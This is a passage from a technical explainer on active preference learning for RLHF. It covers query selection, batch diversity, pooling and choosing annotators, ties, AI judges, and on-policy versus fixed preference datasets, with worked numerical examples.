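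As DPO works through a dataset, ADPO requests a label for each pair on which the model's confidence is at or below the threshold. For the other pairs, it trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label, as if an annotator had given it. DPO already computes the reward difference used to measure confidence, so selecting pairs takes almost no extra computation.

Ji and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a dataset with 62,000 labelled comparisons. The benchmark average below covers TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and two tests of commonsense reasoning.

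| Training method | Labels used | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on every comparison | 62,000 | 62.80 |
| ADPO, ignoring confident pairs | 34,000 | 62.90 |
| ADPO with pseudo-labels | 16,000 | 65.88 |

The middle row tests selection alone. It matches ordinary DPO while using 45% fewer labels, but ordinary DPO improved little after about 30,000 labels on one benchmark and after even fewer on the other two, so 34,000 randomly chosen comparisons might have done just as well.

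The pseudo-labels account for nearly all of the improvement in the last row, and more than three-quarters of that improvement is on TruthfulQA. The same ADPO model scored slightly below DPO on two benchmarks where GPT-4 models judge open-ended answers. It scored 7.20 against 7.41 on MT-Bench, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 12.7% against 13.6%. ADPO beat DPO on both benchmarks with a second base model.

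It is also odd that the pseudo-labels help so much, because about 24% of them contradict the labels in the dataset. With the threshold of 1.3 that Ji and colleagues used, a well-calibrated model would be right on at least 79% of these pairs. Their model was right on 76%, so it was somewhat overconfident.

A small reward difference is a poor substitute for zᵀM⁻¹z for finding coverage gaps. In the running example with M = diag(100, 100, 100, 4), suppose the estimated weights are 2 on the first feature and 0 on the fourth. A pair with z = (1, 0, 0, 1) has a confidence of 2, so ADPO would skip it and train on its predicted label. But the standard error of that reward difference is about 1.0, and nearly all of it comes from the fourth feature. Like predictive entropy, ADPO's rule would also request labels for almost identical responses.

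### Gaps that move during training

In the linear theory, a direction's meaning is fixed, so every comparison along it adds to the same count, but a neural network's features change as it trains. Suppose the fourth feature in the running example at first responds to a phrase such as "I'm not sure", which separates the responses in only four comparisons. After more training, it may respond to any expression of doubt. If the responses in 40 of the old comparisons differ in that way, the gap has mostly closed without any new judgements. Training can also open a gap by splitting a well-covered feature into two that the old data can't tell apart.

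Some of these changes are harmless. If the network doubles the fourth feature and halves its weight, every reward stays the same, but the smallest eigenvalue of M rises from 4 to 16. A comparison along that direction still scores 0.25, because z doubles too and 2²/16 equals 1²/4. Any invertible linear change to the features also leaves the scores unchanged, provided the learner recomputes M and the regulariser is negligible. So with learned features, the ranking by zᵀM⁻¹z is more trustworthy than the smallest eigenvalue, which depends on how the network happens to scale its features.

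The recomputation is essential because a matrix built from old features and a candidate described by new ones don't belong to the same space, so a score that combines them has no clear meaning. ActiveDPO recomputes the gradients of all earlier comparisons with the current model in each round. For a developer with 100,000 offline comparisons, that would require another pass over the whole dataset before every batch. A frozen embedding with a small network on top, as in the methods of Shen and colleagues and Melo and colleagues, requires much less computation.

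Gaps also differ from one model to another. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on two separate sets of example responses, then trained both models on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that gave the best result for one model gave the worst for the other, presumably because their earlier training had left them with different things to learn. Queries that one team selected for its model may therefore be of limited use to another team.

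### Choosing a batch without near-duplicates

Retraining a large model after every answer is impractical, and annotators work in parallel, so the learner normally selects dozens or hundreds of queries at once. The highest-scoring queries can then all be near-copies of one pair, as with APO's batches.

Suppose M = diag(100, 100, 4, 4), and the pool contains fifty pairs with z = (0, 0, 0, 1) and fifty with z = (0, 0, 0.95, 0). The first kind scores 0.25 and the second about 0.226, so the ten highest-scoring pairs are all of the first kind. Adding them as a batch raises the fourth eigenvalue to 14 but leaves the third at 4, so the smallest eigenvalue doesn't improve.

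If the learner instead adds z zᵀ to M after each pick, the remaining pairs of the first kind drop to 0.20 after the first pick, so it switches to the second kind. It keeps alternating, and the ten queries are split evenly between the two kinds. M becomes approximately diag(100, 100, 8.5, 9). ActiveDPO selects its batches this way, computing gradients only once per batch.

Shen and colleagues use a shortcut that scores the whole pool in one step. They start from the determinant with every candidate included and calculate how fast it would fall if they reduced the weight of each one. For the Fisher rule, this amounts to ranking the candidates by

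p̂(1 − p̂) zᵀA⁻¹z,

where A is the total information in the pool (plus the past data, in the second version). Duplicates lower one another's scores because A counts all of them. If the pool contains fifty exact copies of a pair, none of the copies can score above 1/50, whereas a pair that is alone in its direction scores close to 1. The shortcut can therefore err the other way and select none of the fifty, even though one of them would have been well worth asking about.

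BALD is harder to correct because its scores come from the trained ensemble, which doesn't change until the answers arrive. Scoring a whole batch exactly would require considering every combination of answers, about 10¹⁵ for a batch of 50. Approximations such as BatchBALD exist, but Melo and colleagues think even these require too much computation at the scale of language models. In their experiment, about 30% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were repeats.

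Their own method, the Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling (BAL-PM), leaves the BALD scores alone and adds a term for the variety of the prompts:

BALD score + β × prompt entropy.

Here β, which is unrelated to the β in DPO, sets the balance between the two terms. The entropy term measures how widely the selected prompts spread over the language model's embedding space. A prompt gets a high value if it has few close neighbours, and the value falls each time the learner selects one of those neighbours. The algorithm updates the neighbour count after every pick, so a second comparison for the same prompt has a lower value than the first.

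With this term, nearly every batch contained only distinct prompts until the supply of about 14,000 began to run out. BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer human labels than random selection to predict held-out Reddit judgements equally well, and about 68% fewer for the news summaries. The reduction on Reddit was about the same for the two larger base models. BAL-PM also did better than three methods that add randomness to the BALD scores to diversify a batch.

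These results are more solid than most in this literature in one respect, because people provided the labels. But they concern the accuracy of the preference model, and Melo and colleagues leave its effect on a trained policy for future work. They also warn that the entropy term could favour nonsensical prompts, because these may lie far from everything else in the embedding space.

Prompt variety differs from coverage in M. Two unrelated prompts can have response pairs that differ only in length, so both comparisons add to the same direction in M, yet BAL-PM gives the second one full credit for its new prompt. Conversely, one prompt can have one pair that differs in accuracy and another that differs in tone. These add to separate directions in M, but BAL-PM scores the second lower because its prompt is repeated. M would be the better guide if φ were perfect. With learned features, varied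 prompts offer some protection against differences that φ has missed.

Smaller batches reduce the problem. Shen and colleagues tried batches of 125 to 1,000 labels and found that their Fisher rules did better with smaller ones, because the model's features and predictions were more up to date at each selection. However, annotators have to stop and wait more often while the model retrains. The wait is a few minutes for a small network on fixed embeddings, but a method like ActiveDPO also has to generate new responses and compute gradients again for each batch.

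## Who should be asked, and what can they answer reliably?

The theory so far treats the annotator as a single person whose answers follow the BTL model. Real comparisons come from many people, who differ in their preferences and in how consistently they judge. A learner with a coverage gap therefore has to decide whom to ask as well as what to ask. The comparisons missing from one annotator's data may already exist in another's, in which case the learner may not need to ask anyone.

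### Borrowing from similar annotators

Off-C²PL, the offline part of the method by Liu and colleagues, searches for such data before anyone answers a new question. It assumes that annotators fall into groups and that everyone in a group has the same preference vector. The groups and their number are unknown. Off-C²PL builds a policy for one person, the test annotator, as follows.

1. Fit a separate estimate θ̂ to each annotator's comparisons.
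2. Give each estimate an uncertainty radius, CI, proportional to 1/√λ_min(M), where M contains only that annotator's comparisons.
3. Link two annotators if ‖θ̂₁ − θ̂₂‖ < γ̂ − α(CI₁ + CI₂).
4. Pool the test annotator's comparisons with those of everyone linked to them, refit θ, and choose a policy pessimistically.

The threshold γ̂ sets how different two linked people may be, and α ≥ 1 sets how cautious the test is. Because the rule subtracts both radii, two linked people have true preference vectors less than γ̂ apart with high probability.

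Suppose Anna's data give M = diag(100, 100, 100, 4), and Ben, who has the same preferences, has M = diag(100, 100, 100, 100). Pooling their data gives diag(200, 200, 200, 104). The standard error of Anna's fourth weight falls from about 1.0 to about 0.2 without any new judgements.

If Ben's preferences differ slightly, his answers also introduce bias. Liu and colleagues bound the suboptimality gap by order

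√d × (1 + γ̂√N_diff) / √λ_min(pooled M),

where N_diff is the number of pooled comparisons from people whose preferences differ from the test annotator's. The 1 in the brackets represents noise, and γ̂√N_diff represents bias. More data reduce the noise part of the bound, but not the bias part if the extra data all come from people who differ, because then √N_diff grows about as fast as the denominator.

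Adding 400 comparisons from Ben, who differs slightly from Anna (γ̂ = 0.1), raises the bracket from 1 to 3. It also raises the smallest eigenvalue from 4 to 104, so the bound still falls from 1 to about 0.59. With γ̂ = 0.5, the bracket is 11 and the bound rises to about 2.2. That increase overstates the harm, because bias would shift the pooled estimate of the weak weight by at most about 0.5, which is less than the standard error of 1.0 from Anna's data alone.

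### When the gap prevents borrowing

The rule would not link Anna to Ben. If the radius is the standard error along the weakest direction, it is 1.0 for Anna and 0.2 for Ben. With γ̂ = 0.5 and α = 1, the right side of the rule is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7. A distance can't be negative, so the two stay unlinked even if their estimates are identical. More data from Ben wouldn't help, because Anna's radius alone exceeds γ̂. More generally, a lemma in the paper shows that even two people with identical preferences need large enough smallest eigenvalues before the algorithm links them.

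The 2026 version by Liu and colleagues presents pooling as a way to improve coverage. Pooling can help annotators with moderate gaps, but those with the most severe gaps are the least likely to get any neighbours.

Two people can agree on accuracy, length and tone but disagree about caveats. If Anna's data contain almost no information about the fourth weight, no test on those data can establish that Ben shares it. A less cautious rule could compare Anna and Ben only along the three directions that both datasets cover well, but using Ben's data to fill a severe gap in Anna's would then require assuming that people who agree on the covered directions also agree on the uncovered one. Off-C²PL doesn't make this assumption, so asking Anna a few new questions is the safer remedy.

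The theory's radii are also far larger than those in this example. With 40 annotators, 95% confidence and a regularisation weight of 0.1, Ben's radius is about 12. Preference vectors have length at most 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. Any threshold large enough to link two people like Ben would therefore allow any difference between their preferences. Links would then depend mainly on who has good coverage and very little on who has similar preferences.

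#### Choosing the threshold

If the smallest distance γ between two groups is known, the learner can set γ̂ = γ, which removes the bias without dropping more links than necessary. Otherwise, Liu and colleagues estimate the threshold from people whose preferences clearly differ from the test annotator's. A difference counts as clear when the two preference estimates are further apart than α times the sum of their radii. A cautious version uses the smallest lower bound on these distances, and they recommend it when bias is the main concern, as with annotators from different regions. The other version uses the smallest upper bound, which suits sparse data from fairly similar people.

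Both versions set γ̂ to zero when nobody clearly differs from the test annotator, so the algorithm pools nothing. A severe gap makes this likely, because a large radius also hides real differences. Anna's gap can therefore block links through both the threshold and the linking rule.

Liu and colleagues also varied γ̂ in an experiment and found that intermediate values worked best. They write that small values merge unrelated people and large values prevent pooling. This contradicts their own rule, under which a larger γ̂ always allows more links.

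### The offline experiment on Reddit annotators

The real data for these experiments came from Reddit TL;DR. Of its 76 annotators, 42 had made more than 1,000 judgements each, and Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 from each of the 42. The offline comparison used 40 annotators, with 100 to 1,000 judgements per person. A synthetic version had 40 simulated annotators in eight groups, with small differences within each group.

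The table shows each method's suboptimality gap as a multiple of Off-C²PL's, calculated from the percentage improvements that Liu and colleagues report. All the methods choose their policies pessimistically.

| Data used for each annotator | Reddit | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Linked annotators (Off-C²PL) | 1 | 1 |
| Groups found by k-means | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Groups found by DBSCAN | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Everyone's | 5.8 | 20.4 |
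| Their own only | 7.2 | 1.04 |
| Nearest neighbours' | 7.8 | 9.3 |

Pooling all annotators did slightly better than treating each one separately on Reddit, but it was by far the worst choice on the synthetic data. The real annotators were probably more alike than the simulated ones, so noise from small samples hurt more than differences in taste. Off-C²PL needed only about 400 comparisons per person to bring its gap on Reddit close to zero.

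However, nobody knows the true preference vectors of real annotators, so Liu and colleagues measured the gap against a policy fitted to the full dataset. The experiment therefore shows how quickly each method approaches that policy, which may not reflect how much the annotators would like the resulting summaries. If that policy was fitted by pooling several annotators' data, the comparison would also favour methods that pool.

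The linking rule, applied as written, could not have produced these results if the feature vectors have length at most 1. With 768 features and 1,000 comparisons, an annotator's smallest eigenvalue is at most about 5 before regularisation. This makes the radii too large to link any annotators at a threshold below 2. The experiment presumably used smaller radii, larger features or a very high threshold.

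Liu and colleagues also reduced the Reddit features from 768 to as few as 100, keeping the directions with the most variance. The gap showed no clear trend. The discarded directions probably included many with little data, so this supports the view that most poorly covered directions in an embedding are harmless.

### Choosing the annotator along with the question

When borrowing isn't possible, the learner can choose who answers each new question. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the pair and the annotator together. They assume that everyone has the same preference vector but that some people follow it more consistently than others:

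P(annotator j prefers A to B) = σ(β_j θᵀz).

Here β_j is the annotator's rationality. At β = 0 the answers are random, at β = 1 they follow the ordinary BTL model, and at high β the annotator nearly always picks the response with the higher reward. Each annotator has a separate β for every topic, since someone may judge economics answers well and music recommendations badly. Liu, Shi and Sun support this by citing Alsagheer and colleagues (2024), who found that people's rationality depends on the type of question. Earlier methods for selecting annotators gave each person a single β for all topics.

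The learner selects comparisons by D-optimality. Under this model, one answer adds β²p(1 − p) z zᵀ to the Fisher information, where p is the probability above. The learner can therefore score each combination of pair and annotator by multiplying β²p(1 − p) by the pair's uncertainty. The factor β²p(1 − p) takes these values for three annotators.

| Reward difference | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
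| 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

When two responses have equal rewards, one answer from the most consistent annotator is as informative as four from the middle one. If an expert has consistency β = 2 and a crowd worker has β = 1, it is worth paying the expert up to four times as much to compare that pair. The ratio falls to about two when the rewards differ by 1, and when they differ by 2, the crowd worker's answer is more informative.

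An inconsistent annotator can reveal more than a perfectly consistent one, whose answers show only which response is better. How often the inconsistent annotator picks the worse response also indicates how large the difference is. This only works if the learner accurately knows β, the annotator's consistency, so it would be unwise to seek out careless annotators for clear cases. It is safer to send experts the close calls, since their answers to easy questions add little.

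Liu, Shi and Sun prove that their estimate of θ becomes D-optimal as the number of answers grows. They also report that choosing both the pair and the annotator works better than choosing only one or choosing at random. Their main theory treats every β as known, but a developer would have to estimate each β from past answers, as Liu, Shi and Sun do with PRISM, which records who gave each judgement. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) also models raters of varying competence when combining offline preferences with online learning.

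Assuming that all annotators share a single preference vector can make a minority preference look like incompetence. Suppose the shared weight on caveats is 0.5 and an annotator's own weight is −0.5. On pairs that differ by one unit of caveats, this annotator picks the response with the higher shared reward only 38% of the time. Since β can't be negative, the best fit is β = 0, and the learner stops querying this person about caveats. Off-C²PL instead assumes that people differ in taste but are equally consistent, so it could treat a careless annotator as someone with unusual preferences.

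The learner can distinguish a firm minority view from guessing by showing an annotator the same pairs again after a delay. An annotator with a firm view will mostly repeat their answers, whereas one who guesses will not.

### Whose gap do the new answers fill?

ADA-Off-C²PL asks the test annotator all its new questions, which makes sense if the policy is for that person. But it starts from the pooled matrix, which doesn't distinguish between annotators. If linked annotators already cover caveats well, the learner will rarely ask the test annotator about them, even if that person's own data contain only four relevant comparisons.

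A developer who trains one model for everyone has the reverse problem. Suppose the 304 offline comparisons in the running example come from 40 people, and two further annotators answer 60 targeted queries along the weak direction. Those two supply 60 of the 64 comparisons in that direction, so the fourth weight mostly reflects their preferences, while the other three reflect those of a fairly broad group.

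The matrix is diag(100, 100, 100, 64) regardless of how many people answer, but the error in the average preference depends on that number. Suppose people's true weights on the fourth direction vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the four old comparisons came from four other people.

| People who share the 60 queries | Standard error of the population's average weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
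| 2 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 60 | 0.26 |

When only one or two people answer the comparisons, differences between people add more error than the noise in their answers. Asking ten people removes most of this extra error, as long as they resemble the population that will use the model. A large enough, representative group matters more for targeted queries than for random ones, because targeted queries concentrate on directions where there are few answers from other people to balance theirs.

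Spreading the queries widely conflicts with sending them all to the most consistent annotators. A developer could set a minimum number of people per topic and then choose annotators by consistency (β). Averaging people's preferences can also produce a single policy that satisfies neither side of a disagreement. If half the population wants caveats and half dislikes them, the average weight on caveats is near zero.

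### Close calls and guesses

Reliability also depends on the pair being compared. Under the BTL model, a close call provides the most information for a given feature difference but produces the least agreement, even among careful people with identical preferences. If each of two such annotators prefers the first response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% for an even match, 61% at a reward difference of 1 and 79% at a difference of 2.

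A developer who replaces random pairs with closely matched ones should expect agreement to fall. A drop in the average from 79% to 61% doesn't necessarily mean the annotators have become less careful. To check, the developer can compare the observed agreement with the agreement the fitted model predicts for those pairs.

Low agreement between annotators can also have two different causes. In one case, everybody is undecided and picks response A half the time. In the other, half the annotators pick A 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time. Two people chosen at random agree 50% of the time in both cases. But if the same person judges the pair twice, with enough delay to forget the first answer, the two answers match 50% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second. Repeated judgments can therefore distinguish a close call from a disagreement between annotators that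 no single preference vector can describe.

The BTL model already accounts for ordinary inconsistency, but not for guessing, where the answer doesn't depend on the responses. If an annotator guesses on a fraction g of even matches, each answer provides (1 − g)²/4 units of information instead of 1/4, even if the learner knows g. If the same person never guesses when the rewards differ by 2, each answer on those pairs provides about 0.105 units. The clearer pair is then more informative once g exceeds about 35%.

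If people guess equally often on all pairs, close calls remain the better choice, because guessing removes a larger share of the information from clear pairs. When people guess half the time (g = 50%), a pair with equal rewards keeps a quarter of its information, while a pair with a reward difference of 2 keeps about an eighth. The case for easier questions therefore depends on whether people guess more on close calls, which a developer can check by repeating questions.

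*Asking Easy Questions*, a 2019 paper by Bıyık and colleagues, accounts for this concern when selecting queries. Its information-gain criterion balances a query's uncertainty against a person's ability to answer it, according to *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026). Like BALD, the criterion assigns no value to a question whose possible answers would be equally likely even if the learner knew the person's preferences.

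### Pairs that are too similar or too different

Two responses can have nearly equal rewards because they are almost identical, so that z is small, or because they differ greatly in ways that cancel, as when one is more accurate and the other much clearer. The BTL model gives both kinds of pair the same p, and the determinant rule strongly favours the second kind because its z is larger. But the annotator then has to weigh accuracy against clarity, which may also be difficult.

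Nadagouda and colleagues treat both extremes as unreliable. They represent a person's preferences as an ideal point w in the embedding space, and assume that the person prefers whichever item is closer to it. In their response model, the noise grows with an item's distance from w. If D₁ and D₂ are the squared distances to the two items, the probability of choosing the first is

σ((D₂ − D₁) / (s√(D₁² + D₂²))),

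where s sets the noise level. Suppose the person is at 1 on a line, the learner's estimate is 0, and s = 0.3. The learner asks about two items at equal distances on either side of its estimate.

| Positions of the two items | Chance of choosing the closer one |
|---|---|
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 71% |
| −1 and 1 | 97% |
| −10 and 10 | 71% |

In the first row, the items are too similar to tell apart reliably. In the last row, both are far from what the person wants, so the difference between them is small compared with the noise. If the noise were constant, the last pair would be the easiest of the three. Under this model, a large separation makes an answer unreliable only when both items are about equally bad. If one item is at the person's ideal point and the other is very far away, the choice is nearly certain.

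An annotator comparing summaries may find it hard to choose between one that is far too long and one that is far too short, even though the two differ greatly in length. The determinant rule tends to choose such pairs.

But the response model is an assumption about people, and the summary experiment did not test it. The experiment compared selection methods by how well they predicted one person's preferences and how long they took to choose a query. It didn't measure whether people answer more consistently when the pairs are moderately different. A developer could easily check this by repeating some questions at several levels of difference.

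### Writing a query to order

If the pool lacks a suitable pair, the learner can try to construct one, which is called query synthesis. Info-Synth, the method of Nadagouda and colleagues, first chooses positions for the two items in the embedding space. It centres the pair on the current estimate of w, so that both answers are equally likely. It then separates the items along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain and sets the distance between them by a one-dimensional search. In the linear theory, the most uncertain direction is also the least covered, so Info-Synth targets the same gap as the lemma of Liu and colleagues, but it also limits how far apart the responses are.

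Researchers were constructing queries well before the approach was used with language models. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions (2018)* constructs pairs of trajectories so that either answer will rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. Computing these queries one at a time kept people waiting, so the method produces them in batches.

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) finds that learning from passively collected comparisons is generally hard when answers are noisy, but gives theoretical guarantees of efficient learning when the learner designs its own queries. It acknowledges the common objection that people may be unable to interpret artificial queries, but argues that the approach can save considerable annotation work even if it needs practical adjustments.

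Constructing an ideal pair in an embedding space is a serious problem for text, because a point in that space may not correspond to any readable response. Nadagouda and colleagues instead search for existing pairs that resemble the ideal one. Their methods match the pair as a whole, because matching each item separately to its nearest neighbour can fail: two small shifts may change the direction from one item to the other.

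For Reddit TL;DR, the method embedded the summaries with a 350-million-parameter language model and reduced the embeddings to 128 dimensions. It kept only the 60% or 20% of available pairs closest to the ideal and scored those by information gain. For the one annotator tested, it predicted preferences about as well as scoring every pair and chose queries much faster. It saved computation, but this test doesn't show that it saved labels compared with an exhaustive search.

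The developer can also construct a query by asking a language model for two versions of the same answer that differ only in the property of interest, such as an added caveat. Liu and colleagues similarly propose pairing an uncertain prompt with contrasting responses. The annotator then has one visible difference to judge, and z should lie mostly along the weak direction. But this requires knowing what the direction represents, and an eigenvector of M may have no simple description. The developer should also compute z for the finished pair, since the model may also have changed the length or tone.

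### Ties, repeated labels and new questions

An annotator who sees no difference has to guess if the form offers only A and B. A tie option can preserve this information. A standard extension of the BTL model, by P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper (1967), gives the probabilities

P(A) = σ(u − c), P(B) = σ(−u − c), P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B),

where u is the reward difference and c sets how readily the annotator declares a tie. Choose c so that an even match produces a tie one time in three. An answer to that pair then contains about 0.30 units of Fisher information, compared with 0.20 if the annotator has to toss a coin whenever they would have declared a tie. So the tie option makes each answer worth about 50% more. The benefit is similar at a reward difference of 2.

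The learner gets this benefit only if its model includes the ties. If it deletes them and fits the ordinary BTL model to the remaining answers, it overestimates small reward differences by about a third, because the ties were evidence that those differences were small.

"Cannot tell" should be a separate option from "tie". A tie means the annotator understood both responses and found them about equally good. An annotator who can't check a legal argument has provided no evidence that two legal answers are equally good. In the model of Liu, Shi and Sun, that annotator has a β near zero for legal questions, so the pair should go to someone else.

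A developer has to choose between collecting several labels for each pair and asking about more pairs. If the linear model is exactly right, a second independent label on a pair adds the same z zᵀ as a label on another pair with the same feature difference, so the two choices are equally good. But real features miss things, so the model's predicted reward difference has an error specific to each pair. Repeating the question gives a better estimate for that pair but doesn't average out this error.

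Suppose these shifts have a standard deviation of 1, all the pairs are close calls one unit apart along the weak direction, and the budget is 60 labels. The standard error for the weak weight is about 0.29 with sixty pairs labeled once each, and about 0.39 with twelve pairs labeled five times each. Labeling new pairs is therefore usually better for estimating θ than collecting more labels on the same pairs.

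Some repetition is still worthwhile because, without it, the learner can estimate an annotator's consistency only by relying on its current estimate of θ. The developer could reserve a small part of the budget for repeating comparisons, both with the same person to measure consistency and with different people to see whether preferences vary.

### Sending some pairs to an AI judge

A language model can also act as an annotator. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun includes reinforcement learning from AI feedback among the extensions of RLHF. In the models above, an AI judge has its own preference vector, which may differ from people's. Its labels are cheap enough to collect in numbers that average out nearly all the noise, but collecting more of them does not remove the bias caused by that difference.

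Suppose the developer has 64 human comparisons along the weak direction, and the AI judge's weight there is wrong by 0.3. The human data alone give a standard error of 0.25. If the developer adds 35 AI labels and treats them like human ones, the typical error falls slightly, to about 0.23. With 1,000 AI labels it rises to about 0.29, because the estimate has moved almost all the way to the judge's weight.

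The developer can estimate the judge's bias by giving it pairs that people have already compared. This works well along strong directions, which have about 100 human comparisons to check against. The weak direction has only four, so a judge that agrees with people everywhere else could still have the wrong sign there without anyone noticing. The same difficulty prevents Anna from borrowing Ben's answers.

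This suggests having the AI judge label pairs whose feature differences lie mostly along directions that people have already covered, and having people answer the targeted queries. As people answer more queries along the weak direction, the developer can test the judge against their answers and give it more of the work if it agrees with them. The score zᵀM⁻¹z can help divide the pairs, provided M contains only human comparisons. If M also included AI labels, a thousand of them would make the gap appear closed, and the learner would stop asking people about it.

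An AI judge's confidence isn't enough to make this division safe. In ADPO, about a quarter of the model's confident pseudo-labels disagreed with the dataset's labels. An outside judge may do better, but its confidence reflects its own preferences, and only human answers can show whether people share them.

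## Do newly collected comparisons beat a larger fixed dataset?

A developer whose preference dataset has gaps can collect more comparisons of the same kind or have people compare responses that the current policy has just written (on-policy comparisons). The exchange rate for targeted queries assumed that the learner chooses each new question to fill a gap. On-policy comparisons might help without such targeting, because a policy in training writes responses that the old data lack.

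Some papers call training "online" if the policy samples fresh responses during training, even when a reward model fitted to the old comparisons scores them. Others also require people to judge those responses. Only new human judgements add information about θ, so a result about fresh responses alone doesn't show whether new comparisons are worth buying.

### Fresh responses without new labels

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of learning from the same existing comparisons. DPO trains the policy directly on the dataset. In the standard pipeline, the policy samples its own responses and a reward model scores them. Neither method collects new labels.

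They prove that DPO needs global coverage, the all-policy form of concentrability, in which one constant C limits the probability ratio for every policy. A case with three possible responses shows why. The reference policy produces each of the first two 50% of the time and never produces the third. The first two have equal rewards, so the best policy leaves them at 50% each. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two compared responses change relative to each other. If both fall from 50% to 45%, or even to 5%, the loss stays the same and the third response gets the remaining probability. In either case, the KL divergence is infinite because the reference policy never produces the third response, so J is minus infinity.

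The problem remains even if DPO learns accurate rewards for the first two responses. With β = 0.1, an implicit reward only 0.01 too low on both moves about 9.5% of the probability to the third. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the KL divergence would be finite, but C would be extremely large.

The standard pipeline avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on responses that the policy itself writes. As soon as the policy starts writing the third response, the penalty rises. If the learned reward always lies between −R and R, the final policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β. The reference policy then has to cover only the policies within that limit, which Song and colleagues call partial coverage. Both methods have a bound on the shortfall in J of the form

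coverage constant × √(error of the learned reward),

and the constant for the standard pipeline is never larger than the one for DPO.

It may still be very large. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, but even a KL divergence of 1 allows a policy to produce a response 10% of the time when the reference policy produces it 20,000 times less often. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the error can grow exponentially.

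The example also treats the three responses as unrelated, but shared features can link them. Suppose the responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reference policy writes each a third of the time. If people prefer the second response to the first, DPO lowers the weight on the first feature and raises the weight on the second. A shift of 1 in each weight changes the three probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%. The third response becomes more likely although nobody compared it, and both compared responses become less likely. This outcome is correct if rewards are linear in these features.

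#### HyPO

Song and colleagues base an algorithm called Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) on their theorem. It runs DPO on the old comparisons and uses unlabelled responses sampled from the current policy to penalise the KL divergence directly. They tested it on Reddit TL;DR summaries with two sizes of the Pythia model, averaging three runs and using GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
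|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

On Llama 3 8B, HyPO achieved a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

HyPO keeps the policy from drifting toward responses that the comparisons don't cover. It doesn't fill the coverage gap, since M contains the same comparisons as before. Plain DPO is therefore a weak baseline for judging new comparisons, because part of any improvement over it may be achievable without new labels.

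### Why on-policy comparisons get better

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses on-policy DPO, which collects new labels in each round. The current policy generates n pairs of responses, people judge them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch alone. The new policy then generates the next batch.

The coverage constant C compares how much features vary across the best policy's responses with how much they vary across the current policy's. If C is 100, a pair from the current policy may provide only a hundredth as much information along some direction as a pair from the best policy would. As the current policy approaches the best one, C falls towards 1, so each batch provides more information than the one before, even though nobody selects informative pairs.

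Ignoring constants, the squared error in θ after a round is about C/n. Kim and colleagues give a crude upper bound of e^(2r) for C, where r is the current error. The table below uses that bound, a starting error of 3 and batches of 400 comparisons.

| Round | Error before | C | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.5 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 0.05 |

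If the starting model wrote the responses for all 1,600 comparisons, the error would be about 0.50. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 144,000. But the first round of new comparisons has no advantage over a fixed dataset, because its responses also come from the starting model. Batches also have to be large enough for the error to start falling. With 40 comparisons per batch, the error after the first round would be about 3.2, no better than at the start.

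The theorem has the same pattern. To reach an error of ε, on-policy DPO needs a total of order

R²/ε² + C × log(R/ε)

comparisons, where R limits the size of θ and C is the constant for the starting policy. Kim and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method restricted to comparisons of the starting model's responses needs order C/ε². The constants are severe, however. Even with four features and modest rewards, those missing from the table multiply the required batch size by more than 45,000.

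If another language model generated the responses in the fixed dataset, the lower bound depends on that model's coverage rather than the starting policy's. A large dataset generated by several strong models could therefore cover the best policy better than the first few on-policy batches from a weak model.

Under a slightly stronger assumption about C, Kim and colleagues recommend large batches early, when coverage is poor, then smaller ones, and a large final batch for precision.

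They also describe a version that needs only two rounds and a number of comparisons that does not depend on C. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, constructed by G-optimal design. The developer can compute that distribution and collect its half of the data before training starts. So fixed data can provide much of the needed information if someone designs it to cover every direction. This is hard in practice because the developer has to solve a separate design problem for every prompt and then obtain the responses it specifies.

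### Combining old and new comparisons

Developers rarely have to choose between old and new data. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), Meta began Llama 2's preference training with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture while it collected 1.4 million more. The paper gives a theory for this kind of training.

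In each round, the algorithm fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far and computes the best policy under it. That policy generates one response to each prompt, and a second policy generates the other. The reference policy can be the second policy if the old data cover the difference between it and the best policy well. Otherwise, the algorithm chooses a second policy whose responses differ from the first policy's in the directions where the reward is most uncertain. A KL limit keeps the second policy from moving further from the first than the expected information justifies.

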